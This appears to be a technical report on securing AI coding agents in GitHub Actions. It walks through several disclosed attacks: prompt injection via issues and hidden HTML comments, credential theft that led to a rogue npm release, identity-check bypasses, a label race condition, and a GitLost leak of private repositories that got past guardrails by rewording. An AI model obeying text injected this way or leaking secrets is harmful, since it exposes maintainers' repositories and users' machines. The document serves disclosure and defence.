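Khan reported the flaw through GitHub's private channel on January 1, 2026, and emailed Cline the same day. Khan followed up on January 8, January 18 and February 7 but received only a ticket number. Khan published the findings on February 9, and Cline removed the workflows within 30 minutes.

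Someone else had probably gained access by then. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, an independent timeline, reports that an account opened and closed multiple test issues on January 31. Khan noticed suspicious failures in the nightly release job between that day and February 3. On February 10 an anonymous person emailed Khan claiming to have working Cline credentials. Khan passed this on to Cline, which replied the next day that it had replaced all the credentials.

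While replacing the credentials, someone at Cline deleted the wrong token for npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. They checked a management page that showed no active tokens, but that page didn't list the exposed one. At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on February 17, somebody used the exposed token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. The only change was a script that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent, on the user's computer. Cline published a clean version about eight hours later and then revoked the right token.

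The harm was small because the intruder chose a harmless payload, but the same access could have delivered malware to everyone who installed the update. Rizwan reports that Cline checked every release since December 21 and found no other unauthorised version, and that no one had changed the source code.

The open triage agent is the likely cause, though the evidence is circumstantial. Khan wrote that the intruder's first step was unclear and that the triage workflow was the most obvious route. Cline's post-mortem presents the workflow as the source of the exposure but includes no record of the theft.

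Several decisions had to go wrong. The wildcard removed the check on who could start the agent, shell access let anyone who misled the model run commands, and the shared cache connected a job with few permissions to one with many. Then Cline missed the report and failed to revoke the token. The wildcard and the shell access were both set in the same workflow step.

Cline's fixes addressed nearly all of them. It removed the triage workflows, stopped using the cache in publishing jobs, and replaced its long-lived npm tokens with proof of identity that GitHub issues for each release. Staff must now test that an old credential no longer works. At the time of the post-mortem, Cline was still setting up a formal process for vulnerability reports. It says any future automation of this kind will be read-only, without shell access.

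### Why maintainers open the gate anyway

Cline's maintainers used the wildcard because they wanted an agent to give a first response to new issues, and the default settings would have limited it to those opened by people who can label their own issues. GitHub says such agents let maintainers understand incoming issues without reviewing each one by hand, and Daelman says maintainers turn to them because the number of issues and pull requests keeps growing. Large projects use them too. Apache CloudStack, which makes software for running cloud services, has an *Issue Triage Agent* built with GitHub's agentic workflows.

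Listing names doesn't solve this, because a maintainer can add a regular contributor who lacks write access but can't predict who will report a bug for the first time. The maintainer has to either use the wildcard or have a person approve each issue.

Maintainers can also let only collaborators create issues. In August, GitHub relaxed this restriction so that people with the triage role can create them too (*Triage role can bypass issue creation restrictions*, 2026). The restriction keeps strangers' new issues away from the agent, but it also keeps their bug reports from the maintainers. For most public projects, that is a lot to lose just to protect an agent that labels issues.

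Researchers who have studied these failures disagree about whether the wildcard is ever acceptable. Khan advised Cline to disable the triage workflow temporarily and then restrict its tools, keep caches out of release jobs and separate the nightly credentials. Khan's list does not include closing the workflow to outsiders. RyotaK recommends against the wildcard even when the agent has no obvious way to send data out, arguing that Claude Code's permission system isn't strong enough for untrusted input. RyotaK had reported around 50 ways to bypass that system and run commands.

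The disagreement is about how far anyone can trust limits inside the run. RyotaK's record and the second Gemini CLI flaw are both good evidence against relying on a list of permitted commands when the agent has a shell. They are weaker evidence against an agent that has no shell and can only propose labels for a separate job to apply. If the labelling project let anyone start an agent of this second kind, a stranger could still get a wrong label applied or waste some of the model budget. The maintainers might reasonably accept that in return for having every new issue sorted. Cline's arrangement would put their releases at risk to save a few minutes of labelling.

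## How checks on identity have failed

Maintainers who keep the default settings rely on the software to identify who caused an event. If it gets that wrong, an outsider can start the agent even though nobody loosened a setting or added a wildcard.

### Any name ending in "[bot]"

On GitHub, an app acts through an account whose name ends in "[bot]". People can't register such names, so the ending reliably shows that the actor is an app. Until January 2026, Anthropic's action also treated the ending as proof of write access, so it looked up a person's permission on the repository but never an app's. RyotaK of GMO Flatt Security reported this to Anthropic on January 12.

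The code relied on the assumption that an administrator had installed, and so approved, any app active in a repository. But a stranger's app can open issues on a public repository without being installed there, so an outsider whose own account the gate would have refused could get through by using an app.

Only the action's automation mode, where the workflow file supplies the prompt, was exposed. It lacked a second check, present in the interactive mode, where the agent waits for someone to mention it, that looked up the actor on GitHub to confirm it was a human user. A labelling agent runs in the automation mode, so a stranger's app could have started it under the default settings.

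Anthropic's *Claude Code GitHub Actions* explains that the human-actor check keeps bots from triggering Claude in a loop. The developers may have thought of it only as protection against loops, which could explain why nobody noticed that the automation mode was missing a security check.

By default, a run of Anthropic's GitHub action could obtain a token from the company's GitHub app with permission to change a repository's code and workflow files. RyotaK found vulnerable workflows in Anthropic's own repositories, including the one that holds the action. An attacker who took over that repository could have passed malicious code on to the projects that use the action. Wiz's *The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions (Part 2/2)* counts more than 12,000 public workflows that use it. RyotaK doesn't report any attack that used the bot flaw.

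Anthropic fixed the flaw on January 16 by running the human-actor check in the automation mode too. This fix stopped the Linux kernel testing project's code reviews. Anthropic scored the vulnerabilities in RyotaK's disclosure at 7.8 out of 10 on CVSS, a standard severity scale, and paid $4,800 in total. More fixes and new bypasses followed between February and April. According to The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic's own Claude Code action*, version 1.0.94 of the action contains the patches.

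The fix refuses bots by default, but the action still identifies a listed bot by its name alone. Wiz points out that a listed name may be available to register, perhaps because the author misspelled it, and that whoever registers it can then start the agent. Wiz calls such entries "Dangling GitHub Apps".

OpenAI's action checked for the same ending, but only if the workflow's author had turned on its bot setting. OpenAI added its list of individually named bots following Wiz's research. The flaw RyotaK reported was worse because it didn't depend on a mistake by the workflow's author.

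### Two workflows combined

RyotaK also found that an outsider could combine two workflows to gain more access than either would have given alone.

One was Anthropic's example triage workflow, which had a wildcard and a token that could only read code and write to issues. The other was the workflow that Anthropic's setup creates by default. It could obtain the much more powerful token of Anthropic's GitHub app, but it ran only when someone with write access mentioned Claude.

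An outsider who took control of the triage run could use its permission to edit issues. If a maintainer then wrote an issue that mentioned Claude, the outsider could change the text before the second agent read it. The second gate would look up the maintainer and correctly find write access, but the agent would read the outsider's words. A successful injection could then let the outsider change the project's code.

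Each gate correctly judged the account it checked. The mistake was to consider the triage workflow's permissions in isolation, because permission to write to issues also let it write the other agent's input. Anthropic's action now ignores issues and comments edited after the triggering event. Maintainers with more than one agent still have to check what each agent can write that another will read.

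### Account numbers that contain other account numbers

GitHub also assigns every account a number, so a list of numbers avoids the problem of names that strangers can register. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing company, used such lists on four of its public repositories in CodeBuild, a service that builds and tests code when something happens in a repository. *CodeBreach*, which Wiz published on January 15, 2026, describes how Wiz researchers got past the lists. No language model was involved, but an allowlist for triggering an agent can fail in the same way.

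Building a stranger's pull request usually means running the stranger's code, so the four AWS projects let only listed maintainers trigger builds. Each project's list was a regular expression, a pattern for searching text, made of account numbers separated by vertical bars, which mean "or". Such a pattern matches any text that contains one of the numbers, unless the author adds anchors, the characters `^` and `$`, to mark where the text must start and end. The projects had left out the anchors, so the pattern also matched longer account numbers that contained a listed one.

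Suppose a project permits two maintainers, with the invented account numbers 482913 and 730265, and writes the pattern as `482913|730265`.

| Account that causes the event | Without anchors | With anchors |
|---|---|---|
| 482913, a maintainer | Admitted | Admitted |
| 215482913, a stranger | Admitted, because the number contains 482913 | Refused |
| 482931, a stranger | Refused | Refused |

The anchors are also easy to add incorrectly. They have to apply to the whole list, which requires parentheses, as in `^(482913|730265)$`. Without the parentheses, the pattern accepts any number that starts with 482913 or ends with 730265.

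A stranger can't choose an account number but can wait for a suitable one, because GitHub assigns them in sequence. Accounts from 2008 have five-digit numbers and recent ones have nine-digit numbers. Wiz estimated that GitHub issues about 200,000 new numbers a day. At that rate, a new number that ends in a maintainer's six-digit number comes up about every five days, and a match for a seven-digit number comes up about every fifty. The maintainers on the AWS lists had six- or seven-digit numbers. Because shorter numbers are matched more often, the flaw made the oldest accounts the easiest to imitate, and those often belong to the people a project trusts most.

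Apps get numbers from the same sequence, and Wiz obtained a matching number for its own app. The app's pull request triggered a build, which exposed a credential with full control of the repository for AWS's JavaScript software development kit. Wiz estimates that 66% of cloud environments contain this kit, and AWS uses it in the web console where customers manage their accounts.

Wiz reported the flaw on August 25, 2025. AWS anchored the patterns and revoked the credential within two days. It later checked its logs and found that nobody else had used the flaw.

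AWS's *Unanchored ACCOUNT_ID webhook filters for CodeBuild* (2026) attributes the problem to the configuration of the four projects, not to CodeBuild itself. That is accurate, since CodeBuild applied the patterns it was given, but the design of the setting made the mistake likely. The April 2026 version of AWS's *GitHub webhook events* still anchors its example patterns for branch names but leaves the account number in another example as a plain `12345`. That example blocks the account, so the missing anchors would only block some extra people. The same pattern in an allowlist would recreate the flaw.

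Several of AWS's own teams made this mistake, so better instructions probably aren't enough. A setting that accepted only complete account numbers would have prevented it. AWS has since added an option, which Wiz recommends, that holds a pull request's build until someone approves it in a comment.

### When the recorded actor is someone else

A gate can match an account exactly and still check the wrong one. GitHub records two accounts for each run. According to *Available contexts*, `actor` is whoever triggered the initial run, and `triggering_actor` is whoever started the current one. The two can differ when somebody re-runs a job. A re-run now has the privileges of `actor`, even if someone else started it, but until the summer of 2022 it had the privileges of the person who re-ran the job. *Differentiating triggering actor from executing actor* (2022) announced the change, which was meant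 to make re-runs behave consistently.

Suppose the labelling project refuses a stranger's issue, and a maintainer re-runs the job to find out what went wrong. A gate that checks `actor` refuses the issue again, because that field still names the stranger. The `triggering_actor` field names the maintainer, so a gate that checks it instead lets the stranger's text through.

Reading `actor` doesn't solve the problem when one workflow starts another. Suppose the three maintainers use the `workflow_run` event to start a second agent that drafts a fix whenever the labelling workflow finishes. microsasa's report on GitHub's agentic workflows, *pre_activation role check fails for workflow_run events (should use workflow-based trust)*, lists the recorded actor of a chained run as `github-actions[bot]`, GitHub's own automation account.

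That account has no role in the repository, so the role check failed and the entire workflow was skipped without an error. This made it impossible to chain agents while the role check was in place.

Users of Cursor, a code editor with built-in agents, have had a similar problem. In the forum thread *Checks completed automation does not trigger for private org repo*, a user had set an agent to start when tests finished on their own pull requests. The filter compared the user with the account that reported the test results, often a bot, so it skipped the run and left the run history empty.

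Saltzer and Schroeder expected people to notice a mistaken refusal quickly, but that is less likely when the software skips a run silently. A workflow author who finds the cause may set `roles` to `all`. The chain then works, but the workflow no longer checks anyone's role, whichever event starts it. Listing the automation account under `bots` is a narrower exception, but it still doesn't distinguish a chain that a maintainer started from one that a stranger started, because the same bot can appear as the actor in both.

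microsasa suggested basing trust on the earlier workflow instead. GitHub already does something related when it converts an agentic workflow into an ordinary workflow file. GitHub adds a condition that the earlier run must come from the same repository and not from a fork, and it warns authors who haven't limited which branches count.

Those conditions establish where the earlier run took place but not who caused it. In the labelling project, a stranger who opens an issue starts the first workflow in the maintainers' own repository and on the default branch, so the chained run would meet all the conditions. Trusting the earlier workflow is reasonable only if it blocks outsiders. Otherwise, the second gate must identify and check the account that started the first run.

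A stranger can also trigger an event that records a trusted bot as the actor. Several popular projects let Dependabot, GitHub's bot for updating dependencies, start Anthropic's action. Wiz found that an outsider could get Dependabot to act on the outsider's pull request, which made Dependabot the recorded actor. In Wiz's test, the action refused a run under the outsider's name and then accepted one under Dependabot's.

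Neither an account number nor exact matching would have caught this, because the actor really was Dependabot. zizmor's *Audit Rules*, the documentation for a tool that finds security mistakes in workflow files, defines `actor` as the last account to act on a pull request, which is not necessarily the account that created it, and recommends checking the creator instead. SonarSource, which sells code-checking software, warns about the same difference. In response to Wiz, OpenAI removed Dependabot from the bots its action trusts.

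### What a sound check needs

An identity check should use account numbers rather than names, because a name can pass to someone else after its owner gives it up. GitHub gives every workflow both the actor's number and name. Its fork check also compares repositories by number, so renaming a repository doesn't affect the result. But a person reviewing a list of numbers can't tell who 482913 is, so each entry needs a comment with the name, and somebody has to keep those comments correct.

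The whole account number should then have to equal an entry on the list. Patterns are useful for branch names, because an author may want to admit every branch with a similar name, but a project would have no reason to admit accounts because their numbers are similar.

Every kind of actor also needs a permission lookup, which checks a person's role in the repository, or whether an administrator has installed an app there and with which permissions. The lookup should happen at a point that every run must pass through, whatever its mode, because a check that developers have to add to each mode separately is easy to leave out of one.

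Finally, the gate should refuse when it cannot confirm that the actor has permission. GitHub may not respond or may report no role, or the actor may be a type of account that the developers never considered. Anthropic's old check instead approved apps without looking them up.

Refusals should also be visible. Anthropic's action now marks a refused run as failed, which is easier to notice than a silent skip. On a busy public project, this could fill the list of runs with failures caused by issues that strangers opened, so maintainers might prefer a skip that records its reason.

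These checks have to apply to the right account. For the agent that drafts fixes, that is the account that opened the issue, not the bot that connects the two workflows. If a stranger opened the issue, this agent should not start by default. The maintainers may still want to allow it, but they should decide that deliberately, not as a side effect of setting `roles` to `all` to get a broken chain working.

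## Permitted triggers that carry other people's text

A gate that correctly admits a maintainer can still let a stranger's text reach the model, because the maintainer may start the agent on an issue the stranger wrote.

Reading the issue before triggering the agent is a good safeguard if the maintainer sees everything the model will read and nobody changes the text afterwards. Researchers showed in 2026 that maintainers can't be sure of either condition.

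### Hidden text in an assigned issue

In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan disclosed an attack called "Comment and Control", which Guan found with help from Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, it worked on Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI action and GitHub's Copilot agent. The Anthropic and Google agents started automatically when an attacker posted something, while Copilot started only when someone assigned it the attacker's issue.

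That manual step didn't stop the attack because the person assigning the issue couldn't see it. GitHub issues can contain HTML comments, which remain in the source text but don't appear on the page. The attacker put instructions in one, and Copilot read them. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* reports that the agent then exposed four credentials, despite GitHub's filter for sensitive variables, secret scanner and network firewall.

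The "ready for agent" label in the labelling project has the same weakness, because a maintainer can read the whole issue page and still approve text that the page doesn't display. A workflow could delete that hidden text before passing the issue to the model, so that the model receives only what the maintainer can see. This wouldn't stop visible instructions, which a busy maintainer might mistake for part of a bug report.

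GitHub first called the finding a "previously identified architectural limitation", then reopened the report and paid the researchers $500. In March it had published a security roadmap for GitHub Actions that included secrets with a narrower scope and a firewall for outgoing traffic. Neither SecurityWeek nor Techzine mentions a specific fix for Copilot.

Guan also considers the problem architectural because the agents process strangers' text in the same environment that holds their powerful tools and secrets. By that standard, the other two companies' fixes were narrow. Google added more protective instructions to the prompt. Anthropic had rated its own case 9.4 out of 10 and blocked one command. Guan told SecurityWeek that the Gemini agent still had the same tools and that Anthropic's still had more tools than a security reviewer needs.

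### GitLost

In Noma Security's demonstration three months later, no person had to approve the issue. Levi's *GitLost* describes a GitHub agentic workflow that ran when an issue was assigned, read its title and body, and replied with a public comment. The workflow could also read other repositories in the same organisation, including private ones.

Noma's researchers opened an issue in a public repository that looked like a request from a vice president of sales after a customer meeting. An automation assigned the issue, which started the agent. The agent fetched the README files from a public repository and a private one, then posted both in a public comment. GitHub had guardrails against this, but a small change in wording got past them.

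If a project assigns new issues automatically, for instance to divide them among its maintainers, anyone who can open an issue can set off an assignment trigger. This bypasses the insider approval that the trigger seems to require, since assigning an issue normally takes at least the triage role. Levi adds that the attack also worked with other triggers, so replacing the assignment trigger would not have been enough to stop it.

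*GitLost Flaw Lets Attackers Trick GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking Private Repos* quotes Levi, who attributes the problem to a mismatch between where an agent has permissions and where its inputs come from. The workflow had the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to send data out. Willison had used that term in *GitHub MCP Exploited* in May 2025 for a similar attack that Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner found, in which an issue in a public repository also led an agent to reveal private information.

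The private access required more than GitHub's defaults. GitHub's *Cross-Repository Operations* explains that an agent can normally read the current repository and public ones, and that an author must supply another credential before it can read other private repositories. But the `allowed-repos` setting defaults to "all", meaning every repository the credential can reach. An author who adds a broad credential so that the agent can read one private library therefore gives it access to all the other repositories the credential covers, unless they also narrow this setting.

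Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* attributes the leak to an over-permissioned workflow and a guardrail that an attacker could bypass with the right wording, rather than to a lack of defences. That is mostly fair, and GitHub acknowledges that one of its security layers does not protect against misconfigured permissions. Still, a default of "all" makes it easy to misconfigure them.

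Noma recommends giving agents only the permissions they need, limiting what they can disclose in public, and never treating user-controlled content as trusted instructions, according to InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026). The last recommendation is harder to follow because maintainers can't configure a model to reliably separate user-controlled content from trusted instructions.

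According to The Next Web's *‘GitLost’*, as of July 8 GitHub had not responded to The Register or updated its documentation with Noma's proposed warning to teams about sharing keys between repositories.

But the software changed within days. GitHub's *v0.82.12*, a page of release notes, records that a pre-release version of July 13 blocks access to private repositories from public ones by default. Authors who need such access can allow it with a new setting, `private-to-public-flows`. GitHub's *feat* (2026), the pull request that added the setting, describes two forms it can take. The value `allow` switches off the protections for every tool server, but the compiler rejects it in strict mode. A list exempts only the servers it names, and only from one of the protections. The pull request also documents the security implications.

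These changes may not have been a response to GitLost. The release notes and pull request don't mention it when describing them, and according to the pull request, the specification already included the underlying protections. The changes do address the right part of the problem, though. A stranger's issue could still mislead an agent with this default, but the agent shouldn't be able to access the private README.

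### Between approval and reading

Even a maintainer who has seen the whole issue approves it before the agent reads it. The run may wait in a queue, and the runner needs time to start. If the agent then fetches the discussion from GitHub, it gets the current version, including any edits or comments made after the approval.

Anthropic's action helps here because it excludes text edited after the triggering event, as well as comments posted after it. If a maintainer labels an issue at 10:01 and the action collects the comments at 10:04, it ignores a comment posted at 10:02 and a comment posted at 9:30 but edited at 10:02.

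The cutoff also excludes useful text. If the person who reported the bug posts a correction at 10:02, the agent works from the uncorrected report. A maintainer who notices can start another run, so this is probably an acceptable drawback.

A more serious limit is that the cutoff is the time the maintainer acts, not the time they read the page. A maintainer may open the page at 9:50, read it, and apply the label at 10:01 without reloading. If a stranger edited a comment at 9:58, the edit predates the cutoff and reaches the model, although the maintainer never saw it.

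### CodeAnt's finding

In August 2026, Jha's *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run* described a flaw in how Anthropic's action chose the cutoff. Jha works at CodeAnt AI, which sells security testing. Unlike the flaw that let any bot past the permission check, this one didn't involve a mistake about who had started the run.

When a label triggered a run, the action decided whether to allow it by checking the account in the original event record. It set the cutoff by querying the issue's current history and taking the time of the newest event in which anyone had applied a label of the same name. It did not check that this was the event that had passed the permission check.

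CodeAnt tested this with a maintainer and a collaborator who had the triage role. The collaborator could comment and manage labels but couldn't start the agent.

| Time | What happens | Cutoff if the action looks it up now |
|---|---|---|
| 9:59 | The maintainer's task is already in the issue | None |
| 10:01 | The maintainer applies the label, and the gate approves the run | 10:01 |
| 10:02 | The collaborator posts a comment | 10:01, so the comment stays out |
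| 10:03 | The collaborator removes the label and applies it again | 10:03, so the comment gets in |

The gate would refuse a run started by the collaborator's own label event. But if the maintainer's run has not yet looked up the history at 10:03, it wrongly treats the collaborator's event as its own trigger. The comment from 10:02 then appears older than the trigger and enters the prompt.

CodeAnt first ran the action's real code against simulated GitHub responses. The comment reached the prompt when the collaborator reapplied the same label, but not when they applied a different one. Jha's team then gave the agent a maintainer's task that involved copying an approval value from the discussion into a file. The agent copied the collaborator's value, committed the file and pushed it to a local test repository. In matching tests without the later label event, the agent created no file.

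The collaborator's comment contained only the value, with no instruction to the model. A model that resisted every prompt injection could have made the same change, because it would have been following the maintainer's request, using data that should not have been there.

The attack requires a workflow that starts from a label, a collaborator with the triage role, a short window before the action looks up the history, and a task in which the added text matters. Anthropic rated the flaw high rather than critical, at 7.5 out of 10.

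The same thing could happen by accident. If the agent seems slow to respond, a collaborator might remove the label and apply it again. That would move the cutoff forward and admit anything strangers posted in the meantime.

The event that passed the permission check must also determine what the run may read. If GitHub supplies a fixed identifier for that event, Jha recommends carrying it through the whole run. Otherwise, the action should require the same actor, ignore events that occurred after it received the job, and stop if more than one event could match.

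Matching the actor alone is not enough. If a maintainer labels an issue at 10:01 and again at 10:05 to request a second run, both events have the same actor, so the first run could still use the 10:05 time.

CodeAnt reported the flaw on August 5, and Anthropic confirmed it on August 13. As of August 24 there was no confirmed fixed version, so projects that start the action from a label should assume the flaw remains until Anthropic names a fixed release. Jha suggests limiting who can apply the trigger label, or using a trigger that supplies its own cutoff time. A maintainer's comment is one such trigger, because its event record includes the time of posting. Jha also advises reviewing anything the agent produces before other automation uses it.

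### Filtering text by its author

A cutoff excludes late text, but it doesn't judge the text that was there before. GitHub's agentic workflows can do this with integrity filtering, which removes content from the results of the agent's tools if its author or its review history doesn't meet a minimum level. GitHub defines five levels:

| Level | What qualifies |
|---|---|
| `merged` | Merged pull requests, and commits on the default branch |
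| `approved` | Content from owners, members, collaborators and trusted bots, pull requests that don't come from forks, and everything in private repositories |
| `unapproved` | Content from contributors and first-time contributors |
| `none` | Everything else, including content from people with no previous tie to the project |
| `blocked` | Content from accounts on a block list, which the agent never sees |

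Public repositories get a minimum of `approved` unless the author chooses another. This is default deny for text, whoever started the run.

*Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, from GitHub's research group, GitHub Next, explains the comparison. One component, called a guard, contains the GitHub-specific logic and gives each item a set of tags. A second component compares those tags with the ones the agent requires, without interpreting them. The agent may read an item only if the item has every required tag, written *M* ⊆ *T*, where *M* is the set of required tags and *T* is the item's set of tags.

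The levels are cumulative. In simplified form, a member's comment has the tags {none, unapproved, approved}, and a newcomer's has only {none}. An agent that requires `approved` sees only comments with all three tags, so it sees the member's comment but not the newcomer's.

The underlying model also has secrecy tags, which record where data came from. An agent may write to a place only if that place has all the agent's secrecy tags. In GitLost, an agent with access to the private repository would have had that repository's tag, and a public comment would not. The rule would therefore have blocked the comment even after the language model had been fooled. When GitHub Next published its explanation, the system tracked secrecy tags but did not enforce this rule, and the post warns that integrity filtering can't prevent leaks between repositories.

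Integrity filtering also can't detect unsafe text from a trusted author. If an attacker takes over a maintainer's account, everything the attacker posts counts as approved. Trusted authors also quote other people. When a maintainer pastes a customer's email into an issue, the customer's words get the maintainer's integrity level. Dependabot's pull requests often quote release notes that outsiders wrote, and GitHub trusts Dependabot by default.

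The filter removes most of what the labelling agent needs to read. GitHub's *Example*, a guide to automated maintenance, recommends `unapproved` for triage and describes its triage agent as seeing all incoming content, including from untrusted users. These statements seem to conflict, because someone who has never contributed code and is reporting a first bug probably counts as `none`, so the recommended setting would hide the issue. Maintainers who want to label every issue have to choose `none` and rely on other limits.

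They can also admit issues one at a time. An approval label raises an item to `approved`, and a member's thumbs-up can do the same if the project enables reactions. GitHub checks the standing of the person who reacts, but its documented rule for labels depends only on whether the item has the label. A collaborator with the triage role could therefore presumably approve text for an agent they aren't allowed to start. None of the listed rules withdraws the approval if the author later edits the issue.

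### Approving one version

Git, the version-control system that GitHub is built around, makes it possible to approve an exact version of code. Git computes an identifier for each saved version, called a commit, from its contents, so any change a contributor makes results in a new commit with a different identifier. A branch name instead refers to whichever commit is newest on that branch.

Suppose a maintainer reads commit A of a stranger's pull request and approves a run, and the stranger then pushes commit B. A job that fetches the branch by name gets B, which nobody has approved. The Apache Software Foundation, whose repositories by default require approval before they build outsiders' pull requests, warns projects about this and tells them to use the code associated with the triggering event rather than look up the pull request's latest version.

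Apache also says that its approval requirement doesn't help if someone takes over a committer's account, and that it doesn't cover workflows that start from `pull_request_target` or `issue_comment`. Maintainers use these two events, among others, to give an agent its model key.

An agent adds another problem because it reads more than code. Pinning the commit doesn't pin the pull request's title, description or comments, which can still change after approval, and the approved commit may contain instruction files that an agent loads automatically. The approval also depends on how carefully the maintainer reads the changes, and each new push requires another approval. On an active pull request, people may start approving without looking.

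Issues have no commits, but the event record contains the title and body as they were at the time of the event. A workflow that uses this copy gives the model a fixed version. If the agent has to fetch the issue again, the workflow could save a hash of the text at approval and stop if the fetched text doesn't match.

### Passing a number instead of the text

Some workflows give the agent only an issue's number and let it fetch the issue with a tool. Software can check that the value is an integer, and a stranger can't hide a shell command in it. Integrity filtering can also examine the issue's text, because it arrives through a tool. GitHub describes the filter as acting on what tools return, so it probably doesn't cover text that a workflow pastes into the prompt from the event record.

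But the agent uses the number to fetch the issue, so this is still indirect entry. An injection in the issue can then work just as well as if the workflow had pasted the text in. GitHub's labeller without a model was safe with a number because it never read the issue.

Passing a number can even be riskier than pasting the text, because fetched text may have changed since the event occurred. A reviewer who sees only an integer in the workflow file could also easily conclude that no outsider's text reaches the model. A workflow that passes a number therefore still needs an author filter and a cutoff tied to the approved event.

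### A fixed set of outputs

When an agent has to read strangers' text, maintainers can still restrict what it produces. GitHub's agentic workflows do this with safe outputs, a list of the changes an agent may request. The *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* separates the agent's untrusted reasoning from the trusted part that carries out requests, and the software refuses any type of change the workflow's author hasn't declared.

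Declaring the kind of change an agent may make doesn't always prevent leaks. The workflow in GitLost was supposed to post comments, and a comment can contain the whole text of a private file. By contrast, an agent that can only pick one of seven labels conveys at most log₂ 7, or about 2.8 bits, per issue. The example rate limit in GitHub's guide, five runs in 60 minutes, would allow about 14 bits an hour, less than two characters of ordinary text. An attacker with several accounts might get more, but copying out a file this way would be slow and conspicuous.

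This estimate assumes that the agent can do nothing else. GitHub's example labeller also posts a comment explaining its choice, which could let an attacker extract much more information. The maintainers could drop the comment or replace it with a fixed sentence for each label. They should also deny the agent access to private repositories so that it can't reveal their contents.

Since a stranger can still get a wrong label applied, other software shouldn't treat the agent's label as a maintainer's decision. GitHub Next uses "triaged" as an example of an approval label, but a triage agent might apply that label too. If "triaged" were on the labelling agent's list, the agent could raise a stranger's issue to `approved`, and a second agent with permission to change code could then read the issue.

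## Allowlists in reviewed files and central policy

With an opt-in setting, the person who writes a workflow also decides who may start its agent, and at Cline that decision took one line. With a reviewed allowlist, no one can make that decision alone, because someone else must approve each change. Central policy moves the rules out of the workflow and into settings that only administrators control.

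Suppose the labelling project adds a second agent that drafts bug fixes, and the maintainers want five regular contributors to be able to start it. They list the five in a file on the default branch, and the workflow checks that file before starting the agent. Anyone can propose a sixth name in a pull request, but the name has no effect until a maintainer merges the request.

The Claude workflow in Apache Superset, a data-visualisation project, puts a comma on each side of the commenter's name and of every name on the allowlist, so only a whole name can match. This avoids the mistake in AWS's account-number patterns. A separate job replies to anyone the workflow refuses.

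### Who has to approve a change

On GitHub, projects usually assign approvers in a CODEOWNERS file, which names the people or teams responsible for particular files. GitHub asks them to review any pull request that changes those files. An administrator who requires reviews can also require a code owner's approval before anyone merges the change (GitHub, *About code owners*). Without that option, GitHub only requests the code owner's review.

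Maintainers need to assign owners to the list, to the workflow that reads it, and to CODEOWNERS itself. If they leave out the workflow, someone can remove the check without touching the list. If they leave out CODEOWNERS, someone can first make themselves the list's owner. Docs Like Code's *Protecting a Branch so Only the Docs Team Merges and Publishes* describes a Microsoft documentation project whose CODEOWNERS file lists itself among the protected files.

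Removing a name requires the same approval as adding one. That is fine when a contributor leaves on good terms, but it could be slow if someone steals a contributor's account while only one maintainer is awake. It would be reasonable to let any maintainer remove a name alone, since a mistaken removal does little harm, but code-owner rules apply to files and don't distinguish removals from additions. The maintainers would need another way to stop the agent quickly, such as disabling its workflow.

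### Which revision the gate reads

Reviewing an allowlist only helps if the gate reads the reviewed copy. Suppose a stranger opens a pull request that adds their own name to the list, and the workflow reads the list from that pull request's branch. The gate finds the name and starts the agent before any maintainer has approved the change, and closing the pull request afterward doesn't undo the run. Anyone who can open a pull request can get past this gate, so it is no stricter than a wildcard.

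GitHub reads CODEOWNERS from the base branch, the one the pull request would change (GitHub), so contributors can't appoint their own reviewers by editing the file in the pull request. Each branch has its own copy, though, and the copy on an old release branch may still list people who left years ago.

GitHub has also corrected how it checks branch restrictions on environments, which are named deployment targets that can have their own secrets. For pull request events, it now checks the restrictions against the reference the job runs on. It previously checked them against the pull request's source branch, whose name the contributor chooses.

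The allowlist and the job definition can come from different revisions. Pipelines-as-Code runs automated jobs on Kubernetes, an open-source system for running software across many machines. It reads its list of permitted people from the default branch, according to its *Running the PipelineRun* page, so contributors can't add themselves through a pull request. But Red Hat's *Pipelines as Code* says the job definition comes from the submitted branch by default. An outsider still needs approval to start the job, and that approval also covers any changes the outsider made to the definition.

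One of Red Hat's customers asked for a way to use the default branch's definition instead. The request, Red Hat's *Pipelines As Code, Pull Request Pipeline Run Generation Source, PR vs DefaultBranch*, argues that only people who can merge to that branch should be able to change what runs. Pipelines-as-Code now supports this through its `pipelinerun_provenance` setting.

Reading job definitions from the submitted branch lets authors test a new job before merging it. Kubernetes' *Presubmit config inside the tested repo* proposed this approach partly for that reason, but warned that a contributor could define a job that used credentials no existing job in the repository received. It discussed a list of people allowed to change job definitions, but left the choice of a safeguard for later.

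According to Kubernetes' *Inrepoconfig*, administrators must use a central file to enable the resulting feature for a repository and to list the clusters, or groups of machines, that the repository's jobs may use.

An allowlist on the default branch can still fail on GitHub if the workflow accepts `workflow_dispatch`. Someone with write access can trigger that event from any branch, so they could delete the allowlist check on their own branch and run the agent from there without changing the approved list.

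### Prow's owners and `/ok-to-test`

The Kubernetes project tests and merges code with an automation system called Prow. Kubernetes' *OWNERS Files* says each directory can have an OWNERS file that names reviewers and approvers. The file covers everything in its directory, including itself, so approvers also control who becomes an approver.

A change normally needs an `/lgtm` ("looks good to me") comment from a reviewer and an `/approve` comment from an approver. Authors can't give their own change an `/lgtm`, so at least two people have to agree, though an author who is an approver can give the `/approve`. According to Kubernetes' *Plugins*, Prow removes the `/lgtm` when someone adds a commit. However, any collaborator can give an `/lgtm`, so the second person may not know the code well.

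Prow tests a pull request automatically if the author belongs to the organisation or is a collaborator. Otherwise the pull request waits until a member has looked at it and commented `/ok-to-test`. Prow used to search the comments for this command every time it checked whether it could test a pull request. Kubernetes' *New label for trusted PR identification* (2018) replaced the search with a label, which made the check simpler and removed a race condition.

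The label applies to the whole pull request. The 2018 proposal has no step to remove it when the author adds a commit, so it also covers later commits that no member has looked at. Prow's treatment of `/lgtm` is safer in this respect, and a gate for an agent should copy it.

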